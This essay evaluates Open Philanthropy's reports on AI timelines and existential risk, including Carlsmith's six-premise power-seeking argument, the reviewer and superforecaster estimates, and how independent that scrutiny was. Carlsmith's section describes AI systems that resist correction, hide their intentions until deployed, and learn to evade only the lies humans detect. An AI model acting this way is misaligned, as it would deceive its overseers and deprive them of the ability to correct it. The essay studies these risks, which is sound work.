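In a simple case, if the chance of success on the first trial is 1 in *k*, then after *n* failures the chance on the next trial is 1 in (*k* + *n*). If each year since 1956 counts as a trial and the first had a 1 in 300 chance, then after 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of at least one success in the following 16 years is about 4%. Defining trials by the number of researchers or the amount of computation gives a higher probability, because both have grown and recent years therefore count more heavily.

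Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance by 2036, and other reasonable choices gave anything from 1% to 18%. This is slightly below the 10% that Karnofsky had claimed with moderate confidence, but it fits his more confident claim of at least 1%. Davidson was forecasting AI that can match people across the board, which is a slightly different event from the one Karnofsky had in mind. His result still helps to answer the suspicion that only an insider's feel for the technology could make a date within 20 years credible. It also shows that the record of research alone would not quite have justified the foundation's figure, which had to rest partly on insiders' views of recent progress.

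The two growth reports address an objection to the definition of transformative AI. An economy that doubles every two and a half years would be unlike anything in modern experience, so a skeptic might reject the idea before considering any forecast about computers. Roodman's 2020 study looked at the past 10,000 years, over which the growth rate itself has risen, although growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady for the past century. If the growth rate rises in proportion to some power of the economy's size, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. Roodman's fitted curve therefore reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky had defined transformative AI by comparing it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and Roodman supplied data and a model that readers could use to examine whether another acceleration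 on that scale would fit the historical record.

Davidson's 2021 growth report explains why the acceleration might return. In several economic models, greater output supports more people, more people produce more ideas, and the ideas raise output again. The loop weakens once people stop having more children as they grow richer. AI that could do all the tasks people do would restore it, because an economy can build more machines whenever it can afford them. Cotra told Filan that economists surveyed about growth to 2100 gave forecasts centered on about 2% a year, and that the survey had not prompted them to consider these models. Davidson found that the models make explosive growth plausible if AI can replace workers in most jobs. A reader could now dispute the models or that condition separately. Neither growth report directly addresses whether AI will meet the condition by a given date, so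 they do more to remove an objection to Cotra's forecast than to support it.

### Carlsmith's argument about danger

All this work could be correct and AI might still be safe. Carlsmith examined whether AI is dangerous in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Open Philanthropy made public that April. He began from the idea that a system that makes plans will usually find power useful, whatever its goal. If its goal conflicts with what people want, it then has a reason to resist correction, whereas a leaking nuclear plant is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

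He turned this idea into six premises about the period up to 2070, a date he chose so that many readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
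| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
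| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith would have raised it by one or two percentage points to account for catastrophes involving power-seeking AI that do not fit all six premises.

Much of the argument depends on the third premise. Developers choose systems that perform well on tests, but they do not directly control or understand the goals those systems acquire. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to make a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a developer needs only a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and testing, regulation and the fear of liability might help with that. A system could hide its intentions until people put it to use, but only if it cared about later rewards and escaped detection. He gave the premise a 40% probability, though people worried about AI often take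 it for granted.

On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the loss of human control. People might respond to an accident on that scale by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems, and he noted that countries have held back from some technologies before. He thought the situation would look dire by then, but not hopeless.

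#### How it answers Garfinkel

Much of this is what Garfinkel had asked for. Carlsmith wrote with current machine learning in mind, and he did not assume that one system would suddenly leap ahead or that a system would improve itself. He also rejected the idea that a single machine must take over the world. Many competing systems could leave people powerless, just as humans leave chimpanzees powerless even though no one person rules the planet.

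Carlsmith also addressed an objection from Garfinkel's 2020 interview. Garfinkel had said that if progress is gradual, people should notice misbehavior long before it becomes catastrophic and will presumably stop building systems that keep failing. Carlsmith agreed that there would probably be warnings but gave three reasons they might not be enough. First, people can see a problem without knowing how to solve it. For example, a developer who punishes a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would catch. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting which behavior people would detect, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. Third, some developers may carry on regardless, as countries have done with climate change since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

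Garfinkel might reasonably reply that this shows only that disaster is possible. That reply is consistent with Carlsmith's own estimates, since he thinks the third premise is more likely false than true. But the two have put their points of disagreement in writing publicly, which is the kind of debate Garfinkel had said was missing. Carlsmith also disputed the charge that the justifications had drifted. He granted that some arguments had changed over the years, but said that for him and others he knew, the basic worry about powerful agents with bad goals had stayed the same.

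#### The number and its revision

Carlsmith put little weight on his exact figure. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He said he mainly wanted to make disagreement more productive, and the format does help with this. A reader who accepts his other estimates but puts the third premise at 80% gets just over 10%, while one who thinks people would nearly always regain control, and so puts the fifth premise at 4%, gets about 0.5%.

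In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The original estimate was unusually easy to examine because the report gave a probability for each of its six premises. His notes in the report don't update those probabilities, so a reader who has only the report can't tell which of his judgments changed or check how he reached the new total.

The first premise has a similar weakness. Carlsmith based his 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not discuss in the report. He said it drew on recent investigations at Open Philanthropy and the opinions of experts and others, and he invited readers to use their own numbers. Readers can find some of the evidence in Cotra and Davidson but can't reconstruct how Carlsmith weighed it. The report also gives little attention to the last premise, which Carlsmith wrote that he had not thought about very much.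 It mostly leaves out moral questions about what makes a future without human control worse.

Even so, outsiders could now dispute the case for the danger itself step by step. Karnofsky's 2016 posts had given no probability for a catastrophe. Carlsmith laid out his reasoning from capable machines to the loss of control and said where he had doubts.

### Whether grants reduce the risk

Importance is only one of the three criteria Open Philanthropy used to compare causes. Even a large and likely catastrophe is a poor target for grants if nobody can do anything to prevent it. The benefit of a grant can be written as the probability of the catastrophe, multiplied by the share of that probability the grant removes and by the value of avoiding the catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability, but Garfinkel's demand for "leverage" was largely about the share a grant could remove.

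Uncertainty about how much of the risk grants would remove can matter more than uncertainty about the size of the risk. Suppose that $100 million of grants would remove one-hundredth of the risk. The chance of catastrophe would fall by 0.05 percentage points if the risk were 5%, and by 0.1 points if it were 10%. If the grants removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the benefit would be a hundred times smaller in either case. These shares are hypothetical, and the seven reports contain no estimates to replace them. Carlsmith said explicitly that he was not addressing which interventions were available or how they compared with work on other issues.

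Open Philanthropy's 2017 studies of prison release and cage-free hens came closer to addressing this question for other causes. Both tested whether the changes grantees sought would do any good if achieved. A comparable study for AI might have considered how much a particular line of safety research, or a policy center in Washington, could be expected to lower the risk. The foundation's 2017 review of its AI grants was internal.

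The reports help a little with this question, because Carlsmith's premises suggest where a grant might act. Technical research could make safe systems easier to build, which bears on the third premise. Better policy might stop people from using dangerous systems or help them recover control afterward. A funder could say which probability it hopes to lower, but it would still need evidence that its grantees can lower it.

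Forecasts of timing also affect what is worth trying. Cotra told Filan that a plausible case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years would justify more money for AI and more specific plans for spending it, since today's companies, researchers and methods might still be the relevant ones. If she had found no plausible case that it would arrive within 30 years, she would have expected a shift toward slow and general work, such as education or influencing political parties. The foundation would then have had less reason to talk to today's machine learning researchers than to people whose children might become researchers. Cotra clearly explained how one finding could change which grants make sense, but not how much good any of them would do.

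The reports covered neglectedness even less. Cotra said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the part of Open Philanthropy focused on the far future had chosen causes that perhaps ten people were working on. Much of its effort went into persuading others that these causes were worth working on. An outsider could check the number of people in a field fairly easily, so the lack of a long report on it is a smaller omission. But a funder could not learn from the reports when enough people had joined the field to make the next grant less valuable.

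### How AI compares with other causes

Even with a reliable estimate of what AI grants achieve, a funder has to decide how much the distant future counts before concluding that the grants deserve more money than malaria nets. Cotra described three "worldviews" that Open Philanthropy had written about in 2017 and divided its money among. One focuses on people alive now or soon, another gives great weight to animals, and the third, longtermism, prioritizes the very long-term future.

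The longtermist case rests on more than the claim that future people matter. Cotra explained that much of it depends on humanity settling space and becoming very numerous and very safe from extinction. If people stay on Earth and keep facing new dangers, the benefit of preventing one catastrophe today is less likely to last. She and her colleagues were not convinced that extinction risks would still be the top priority in that world. AI's ranking therefore depends on whether humanity is likely to settle space, a question that none of the seven reports set out to examine.

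There is also no agreed way to divide money between the worldviews. One method gives each a share in proportion to how likely it is to be right. Another multiplies that likelihood by how much is at stake, which on most reasonable versions would send everything to the longtermists, because the future could be so large. Cotra favored a mixture that included a third method, "fairness agreements", based on the bargain that supporters of each worldview would have made before they knew what the world was like. A longtermist might have agreed to give up money if the risks turned out to be small, in return for more if they turned out to be large. She suggested dividing perhaps a quarter of the money this way, but found it hard to say what the parties should have expected before they made the bargain.

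This is a candid account of a difficult problem, and it shows that the final choice depends little on the calculations about AI. Someone could accept every number in Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports and still want most of the money to go to global health, because they reject the longtermist view or think it should get a fixed share. The foundation continued to fund all three worldviews.

The comparison is simpler within longtermism because AI work and biosecurity work (preventing catastrophic pandemics) can both be measured by how much they reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. To help with this comparison, Cotra worked on an estimate of how much good the foundation would do with the last dollar it ever spent. A million dollars spent unexpectedly today leaves a million less at the end, so the foundation should make grants that would do more good per dollar than its last dollar would,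 and turn down the rest.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said the foundation thought AI was probably a bigger problem than biosecurity, but that its last dollar on AI would probably do less good than what it could still fund in biosecurity. It therefore wanted to support both. The reports left out this kind of judgment about tractability and how causes compare, and Cotra gave no figures for it in the interview. She also said the foundation's staff used quantitative estimates far less for longtermist causes than for global health and animal welfare, where they could go through lists of hundreds of possible projects and compare the benefit per dollar.

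Cotra told Filan in 2021 that before she began the timelines report, she had made some very crude estimates of the value of the last dollar, meant as lower bounds. She had since returned to the problem, found a better estimate "really hard" to produce, and was changing course.

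## How independent the scrutiny was

Four Open Philanthropy employees wrote the seven reports while the organization was funding work on AI risk. They were examining their own employer's priorities, and a finding that AI deserved little attention would have been awkward for colleagues and worse for grantees. The reports may still be right, but whether they answer the charge depends a good deal on who else examined them, and on whether those reviewers had income, standing or prior commitments at stake.

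### The parts of independence

A report can be independent in some ways and not in others. Its author, or whoever chose the question, may work for the organization with a stake in the answer. Independence also depends on who picks the reviewers, who pays them if they are paid, and whether readers can see the reviews. An outsider may also have the power to force a change, as a journal editor does by refusing a paper until the author fixes it.

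| Part | Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI | Reports on timing and growth |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Staff: not independent | Staff: not independent |
| Who picked the question | Staff: not independent | Staff: not independent |
| Who picked and paid the reviewers | Open Philanthropy picked them, known critics included, and later paid an outside firm to run a second round: partly independent | Open Philanthropy or the authors, plus anyone who chose to comment: partly independent |
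| Whether the reviews are public | Nearly all of them: strong | Some: mixed |
| Whether an outsider could force a change | Nobody could: not independent | Nobody could: not independent |

Carlsmith's announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, includes the usual disclaimer that the views are his own. That left him free to disagree with his employer, but his employer still paid for his time.

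### Testimony and argument

A report can influence a reader as testimony or as argument. Testimony is a careful person's word that they looked into the matter and reached a conclusion, and the reader has to decide how far to trust that person. An argument consists of premises and steps that the reader can check, whoever wrote them. The author's employer therefore matters a great deal for testimony and much less for argument.

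Testimony from an interested party is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks the case for worrying about AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. The funder already believes in the cause, so it would publish a favourable report 90% of the time if the case were strong and 60% of the time if it were weak. Across 100 strong cases and 100 weak ones, it would publish 150 favourable reports, 90 of them for strong cases. Publication alone would therefore raise the reader's confidence that the case is strong from 50% to 60%.

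If an author with no stake would write a favourable report in only 10% of weak cases, the same calculation would raise the reader's confidence that the case is strong to 90%. An unfavourable report from the funder would also have been more informative than a favourable one. If the funder published an unfavourable report whenever it didn't publish a favourable one, 10 of the unfavourable reports would come from strong cases and 40 from weak ones, and the reader's confidence would fall to 20%.

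A reader who works through the argument can change their estimate by much more than ten points, in either direction, without trusting the funder at all. But checking the steps on the page is easier than noticing a consideration the author left out, and an author who shares the funder's outlook may not notice it either. Outside reviewers are useful mainly because they may catch such omissions.

Most of Carlsmith's report works as argument. The exceptions are his 65% for the first premise and his later move to more than 10% overall, both of which readers have to take largely on trust.

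### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of the draft from philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Carlsmith's collection, *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, links to twelve of them, with some of his replies in the text. An academic economist who focuses on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

A reader asked Carlsmith why so few of the reviewers were mainstream machine learning researchers. He answered that he and his colleagues had approached some reviewers because they expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, and wanted the best objections. They chose others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. A few reviews came after an invitation to staff at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research center. He would have liked more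 reviews from machine learning researchers, but learning their reactions in particular had not been the priority.

The table gives each reviewer's probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Some reviewers multiplied their estimates for the six premises, and others gave a separate overall judgment. "None stated" means only that the published summary mentions no tie.

| Reviewer | Position around the time of the review | Funding tie to Open Philanthropy | Overall probability |
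|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Employer was a grantee | Above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Center on Long-Term Risk | Employer's parent charity was a grantee | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | Forecaster | None stated | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosopher, University of Illinois | None stated | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher | None stated | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | *Open Philanthropy* | *Employee* | *5%* |
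| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher, Global Priorities Institute | Employer was a grantee | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | Philosopher, University of Pittsburgh | None stated | 2% |
| Anonymous | Software engineer on an AI research team | Unknown | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics researcher | None stated | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Employer was a grantee | 0.4% |
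| Anonymous | Academic computer scientist | Unknown | Below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | Philosopher, Global Priorities Institute | Employer was a grantee | 0.00002% |

Five reviewers gave higher estimates than Carlsmith and seven gave lower ones, with a median just under 3%. The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. A funder that wanted only reassurance would not have chosen these reviewers or published their reviews.

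At least five of the ten named reviewers worked for organizations that Open Philanthropy had funded, directly or through a parent charity. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field where one foundation supplies so much of the money. The five include the two most worried reviewers and the least worried one, so the ties did not push the estimates in a single direction. But the funding may have influenced who had thought about the subject enough to be worth asking.

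#### What the reviewers were given

*Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) preserves most of the questionnaire. Reviewers sent their answers to Nick Beckstead, who had led the worldview investigations and planned by default to share them with Carlsmith to improve the next version. Reviewers could write to Beckstead separately about anything they wanted to keep from Carlsmith, and could phone or email Carlsmith while reading. The last questions asked for permission to publish the answers and the reviewer's name. None of the 20 questions asked about funding or other ties to Open Philanthropy, so readers have to look up any conflicts of interest themselves.

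Reviewers also saw Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own. Aschenbrenner kept three of Carlsmith's six probabilities, writing of one that he would "accept Joe's 40%", and got an overall estimate of 0.5% by changing the other three. Four reviewers gave the same 80% as Carlsmith for the premise about incentives to build such systems. People asked for a number tend to stay near one they have just read, though these reviewers may have agreed with him anyway. Estimates made before they saw his would have been better evidence.

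Another overlap is that Garfinkel, a real critic of the report, had also helped with it. He wrote in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that the report would probably have changed his mind more if he had not already met many of its points in earlier drafts and conversations with Carlsmith, who thanks him in several footnotes.

#### What readers can do with the reviews

The reviews are most valuable for their arguments. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both ended at 2%, for almost opposite reasons. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that the relevant AI systems would be possible by 2070, and suspected that nobody could build them without coming to understand their goals. The engineer thought the systems were 90% likely to be possible, but saw only a 10% chance that they would go on to cause a trillion dollars of damage, expecting warnings and corrections to come first. Evidence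 of rapid AI progress should therefore worry a reader persuaded by Wallace far more than one persuaded by the engineer.

The extreme estimates are also easier to understand when broken into their parts. Thorstad assigned probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5% to two of the six premises. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other four numbers, his overall estimate would have been about 0.7%, close to Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's.

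Carlsmith's replies sometimes narrow a dispute to one question. Aschenbrenner argued that rival AI systems, companies and armies would keep a dangerous system in check, much as rival states restrain China and society restrains Amazon. Carlsmith compared people to chimpanzees, which gain nothing from competition among humans. He also imagined powerful systems that each try to attract clicks to a different website. They might hold one another back indefinitely while people lost the ability to compete with any of them. The remaining question was whether people without safe systems of equal power could keep up by other means, such as controlling the supply of computing power. Carlsmith thought this would be a temporary fix at best, and readers can judge whether he was right without knowing who employs either man.

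Some of the exchanges also filled gaps in the report. Kokotajlo, who expected powerful AI much sooner than Carlsmith did, pressed him on his forecast of AI progress. In the comments on the reviews, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that roughly the methods of 2020, with a trillion times more computation, would be enough for the systems he had in mind. Kokotajlo had argued that anyone so confident about a trillion-fold increase should also see a fair chance that a million-fold increase would be enough. Carlsmith admitted that he had misread this argument at first, then accepted a version of it.

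An academic skeptic might reasonably decide that an invitation to publish on a forum where most readers already worry about AI is not worth the trouble. One commenter laughed at Thorstad's estimate and told the reviewers to practice assigning probabilities, linking to a training tool on Open Philanthropy's website. Another said that very low probabilities are not wrong in principle, but called some of the numbers "pretty ridiculous".

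### The superforecasters

The foundation's other review used people with less connection to the field. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for reviews by superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. Beckstead had left Open Philanthropy to run the FTX Future Fund, which started the project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took over the cost after the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. The payment was about 0.05% of the $450 million in AI grants that the foundation later counted.

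Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, answered nearly the same questionnaire as the earlier reviewers. They worked alone until September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the 21 could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add forecasts. It collected final answers in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone (median) | Superforecasters after discussion (median) |
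|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant systems are possible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six (overall estimate) | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

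The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their final medians for the first three premises multiply to about 42%, compared with his 21%. But for the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to about 25%. They expected people to build dangerous systems and then to stop them in time. They were also less sure that losing control to machines would destroy humanity's potential. That is partly a moral question, so a forecasting record offers little help with it.

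Multiplying the six final medians gives 0.2%, while the group's median answer to the overall question was 1%. These can differ because the forecaster with the median answer on one premise usually doesn't have the median answer on the next. Of the 21 people who first worked alone, 15 put the overall probability below 1%, five put it between 5% and 15%, and one answered "20% or around 0%", depending on the interpretation.

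This review was more independent than the earlier one. An outside firm, Good Judgment, ran it, and the forecasters had earned their reputations by predicting other things. But Good Judgment had held a previous contract with Open Philanthropy, in March 2020. The forecasters are anonymous, so readers can't check their ties, and four of the 21 declined to publish their reviews. Carlsmith also made small changes to how the public spreadsheet presents the results, after discussing them with the firm. He averaged two sets of answers from one forecaster and replaced another's figures where he thought the written review called for different ones. He disclosed these changes, but an author would not normally edit the results of a test of his own work.

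When the results came out in October 2023, Carlsmith's own estimate was above 10%, at least ten times the group's. He said he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, toward the superforecasters. The written arguments he had read so far had not changed his mind much. He doubted how much a record on short-range questions should count for events decades away, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. He granted that higher estimates from the group would have made him more confident, so to be consistent he had to let the lower ones make him less confident.

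Carlsmith treated the superforecasters' estimates as testimony and discounted them because the arguments behind them did not persuade him. That is reasonable, but by the same standard, a reader who isn't persuaded by his arguments has no more reason to adopt his 10% than Carlsmith had to adopt the superforecasters' 1%.

A separate project found a similar split without using his questionnaire. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was about 2%, compared with 12% for the AI experts. The tournament's designers rewarded forecasters for persuading one another, but one participant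 later recalled hardly any arguing in their own group.

### How the timeline reports compare

Cotra's draft received less formal review than Carlsmith's report. Many people commented on it, some in detail, but nobody in a comment thread is responsible for working through all 200 pages. Open Philanthropy also did not publish a set of reviews for it in which each critic answered the same questions and gave a probability for each step. The lack of formal review matters because Karnofsky's undocumented conversations had been mostly about timing, the subject of Cotra's draft.

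Davidson's two 2021 reports received more independent scrutiny. Academics reviewed both, and Open Philanthropy published their comments. The experts Carlsmith consulted about the brain's computing power were mainly helping with the research. A neuroscientist can explain how a synapse works, for example, without judging whether the final estimate follows from the evidence.

The Good Judgment contract provided a late outside check on timing. The superforecasters' final median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's model estimated a 47% chance of transformative AI, a somewhat different milestone, before 2050. Wording evidently mattered a lot, since the same superforecasters gave an 80% chance by 2070 to the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. Carlsmith thought the definitions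 could allow both the 40% and 80% forecasts but was unsure that they justified so large a gap.

Cotra's median now looks too late, and the superforecasters expected AGI even later. They had less stake in the cause, which removed one of many possible sources of error, but they were probably further from the truth on this question.

### Whether a journal would have been stricter

Peer review at an academic journal would have been more independent. An editor with no connection to the foundation would have picked the referees and could have refused to publish until the author dealt with their objections. Carlsmith and Cotra could leave any criticism unanswered and their reports would still be online.

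In other ways a journal would have offered less. It usually relies on two or three referees, who seldom give probabilities and whose reports normally stay private. Readers learn that the paper passed, which helps those who must take its conclusion on trust, but they don't learn what the most skeptical referee thought. Twelve signed or published disagreements are more useful to readers who want to check the argument. It is also unclear which journal could have judged a 200-page forecast that combines neuroscience, machine learning and hardware prices.

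Of the seven reports, Carlsmith's appears to have come closest to academic refereeing, through a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). In *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, Carlsmith describes the chapter as a shorter version of his report. One of the editors had reviewed the report and put the risk at 0.00002%. His agreement to include the chapter is some evidence of its quality, since a skeptic can think an argument mistaken and still consider it good enough to publish.

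The editors already had ties to the field, though. According to the publisher's page for *Essays on Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute, and Jacob Barrett and Thorstad are affiliated with it. Tarsney, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, co-wrote two of the other chapters. The book's description does not cover how the chapters were refereed. Inclusion in the book is better evidence that academics found the argument worth discussing than that it survived a hostile examination.

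Thorstad has continued his criticism in two later papers. The first, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, was a 2024 working paper for the Global Priorities Institute. The second, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that the leading defenses of a central step in the case that AI is dangerous are too weak to support that step. These papers are independent in a way that the commissioned reviews could not be, because Thorstad chose the question himself and did not have to answer it on Carlsmith's form.

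## Whether the reports were justification after the fact

Reviewers could judge whether Carlsmith's argument was sound, but not whether Open Philanthropy had ever depended on it. The foundation made AI a major priority in 2016 and announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Its own staff wrote the long reports between 2020 and 2023, and these mostly supported the decision. The accusation is that the staff were therefore justifying the priority rather than testing it.

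The facts are right, but the order of events is weak evidence for the conclusion. Auditors also review a company's spending after the fact and usually approve the accounts, but their work is still a test because they might find errors that the company would have to correct. The order matters even less for a funder that makes new grants every year. Cotra's draft came more than three years after the OpenAI grant, but before the foundation gave most of its funding to date for work on AI risk.

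A better test of the accusation is whether the research could have reached a different answer, and whether a different answer would have changed the grants.

### Whether the research could have given a different answer

Most of the beliefs behind the AI program were too vague in 2016 to check later, except those about timing. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more and called this view important to how highly AI ranked. He was fairly confident, though not highly confident, that a "maximally thorough investigation", which nobody had yet done, would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. He thought it would take at least six to twelve months more work to bring his own best guess below 10%. Cotra spent longer than that on her report, mainly from May 2019 to July 2020, so her research was roughly the kind of inquiry he had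 described.

Karnofsky also said what would have lowered his estimate. Apart from the advisors' private list of problems and their own probabilities, he mentioned two kinds of public evidence: expert surveys that placed the 10% point much later, and a clear sign that computers were still several decades from the raw processing power of the brain.

Research could have turned up either. If Carlsmith had concluded that matching the brain takes a million times more computing power than his central estimate, hardware would have needed another 50 years to make up the difference, assuming the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Karnofsky returned to the surveys in *Where AI forecasting stands today*, a summary on his blog, and read a later poll of AI researchers as implying about a 20% chance by 2036. He noted that a minority of the respondents, who were asked slightly different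 questions, gave much later dates.

The table sets the later estimates for 2036 beside his original threshold.

| Whose estimate | What arrives by 2036 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% |
| Cotra, before her research | Transformative AI | 20% to 25% |
| Cotra, after her research | Transformative AI | 12% to 15% |
| Davidson, 2021 | Human-level AI | About 8% |
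| Surveyed AI researchers, as Karnofsky read them | Transformative AI | About 20% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | More than 10% |

Cotra gave both of her figures in the 80,000 Hours interview. Her model's best-guess settings produced a slightly higher 18%, and in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) rounded her 2020 result to about 15%. By any of these figures, her research lowered her estimate. The new estimate was also below the best guesses of several colleagues, who had regarded Karnofsky's "at least 10%" as deliberately cautious. Someone looking for reasons to support a fixed conclusion would have had little use for a number lower than the one those colleagues already believed.

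Her result still cleared the threshold, so publishing it didn't undercut the foundation's position. But the foundation also published Davidson's answer of 8% by 2036 on its own website, although it fell below the threshold and he had chosen that year so that readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's. This is the best evidence that staff were free to reach an unwelcome result.

The contradiction is mild, though, because his milestone was more demanding and he set aside recent progress in AI. Anyone who thought the progress of the 2010s made the technology likely to arrive sooner could reasonably raise his 8% to above 10%. A result of 0.5%, below even the 1% that Karnofsky had been highly confident about, would have been much harder to reconcile with the 10%.

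Karnofsky's own estimate hardly changed while this work was going on. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong thread from December 2025, includes a long reply that is evidently his, since its writer oversaw the foundation's AI work from 2016 to 2022. In it, he pointed to his public statement of late 2021 as the best description of what he believed then and, broadly, for several years before. He thought the probability for 2036 was at least 10%, could sympathize with someone who said 40% or 50%, and had trouble understanding anyone who went below 10% or above 50%.

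His estimate may have stayed stable because it was about right from the start, or because no report was likely to change his mind. We can't tell which from the record, because nobody had said in 2016 how much weight a later report would carry or how far below 10% the estimate would have to fall. The foundation could have made its investigations a much better test by writing this down before Cotra and Davidson began.

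Cotra also gave some direct evidence of advocacy. She told 80,000 Hours that much of her report was "framed as addressing a sceptical academic audience" and aimed to convince those readers that a substantial chance of very powerful AI soon was reasonable. But OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 while she was finishing, which led some of the academics she had been writing for to expect such AI sooner than she did and to want to argue with her for an earlier date. She wished she had published earlier and had "a lot of people arguing with me that it can never happen."

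An author can investigate a question honestly and then write up the answer to persuade. But her aim to persuade makes it more likely that she focused more on objections from people who thought AI was far off than on those from people who thought it was close. Most of her critics in 2025 thought it was close.

### Whether a different answer would have changed the grants

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described philanthropy as "driven by a large number of judgment calls," and he never suggested that grants followed mechanically from a forecast. He also listed AI risk first among the subjects on which his views had shifted. His change of mind was therefore complete and on record four years before Cotra's draft, so the reports cannot explain why the foundation entered the field. They could only have affected how much it spent there afterward, and on what.

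Cotra's account of why she began suggests that the reports were meant to inform the foundation's funding decisions. By early 2019 the foundation was deciding which causes its planned growth would go to. She said that it had previously relied more on deference and on Karnofsky's earlier conversations, and now wanted to "really nail down" the question of timing.

Karnofsky confirmed the plan in the 2020 review, calling the worldview investigations crucial for dividing money between the long-term future and other goals, and for choosing among long-term causes. These decisions were still open and involved large sums, as one would expect if the research was a real test.

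The same review also gives a reason for doubt. While the three timeline reports were still drafts, Karnofsky repeated an earlier forecast that the foundation was "reasonably likely" to put more than half of all its available money into the long-term future. He didn't say what probability of transformative AI would bring that share below half, or what would raise AI's part of it. The foundation had a purpose for the research but had published no rule for setting budgets based on the results.

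#### Yudkowsky's challenge

The 2025 discussion provides more evidence of how staff used the reports. Yudkowsky started it because he believed the reports had mattered too much. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy had held badly mistaken views about AI, based its funding on them, and promoted them at the expense of better ones. His examples of these views were Cotra's median of about 30 years and Carlsmith's 5%. He recalled foundation staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative, and that his own organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, should expect decisions about its funding to rest on roughly those views.

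He asked anyone with inside knowledge to prove him wrong by showing that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial funding before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Evidence that some staff disagreed or that the foundation tolerated dissent would not be enough.

Yudkowsky had an interest in the dispute because his institute had applied for funding and received less than it wanted. The people who replied also had interests. Several had worked for the foundation or for organizations it funded, and by 2025, after rapid progress in AI, everyone had a reason to remember having expected that progress.

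#### What the replies said about money

One commenter, a former researcher at a Berkeley center that the foundation funded, had some knowledge of its views beyond what was public. This person agreed with Yudkowsky that around 2020 the foundation held a median timeline of about 30 years and put the chance of utter ruin at about 10%. But the commenter did not think these beliefs had made much difference to grants for technical research. The commenter reasoned that people nearly always prefer to act on the possibility that AI will come sooner or be more dangerous, because they have a better chance of influencing the outcome in those cases.

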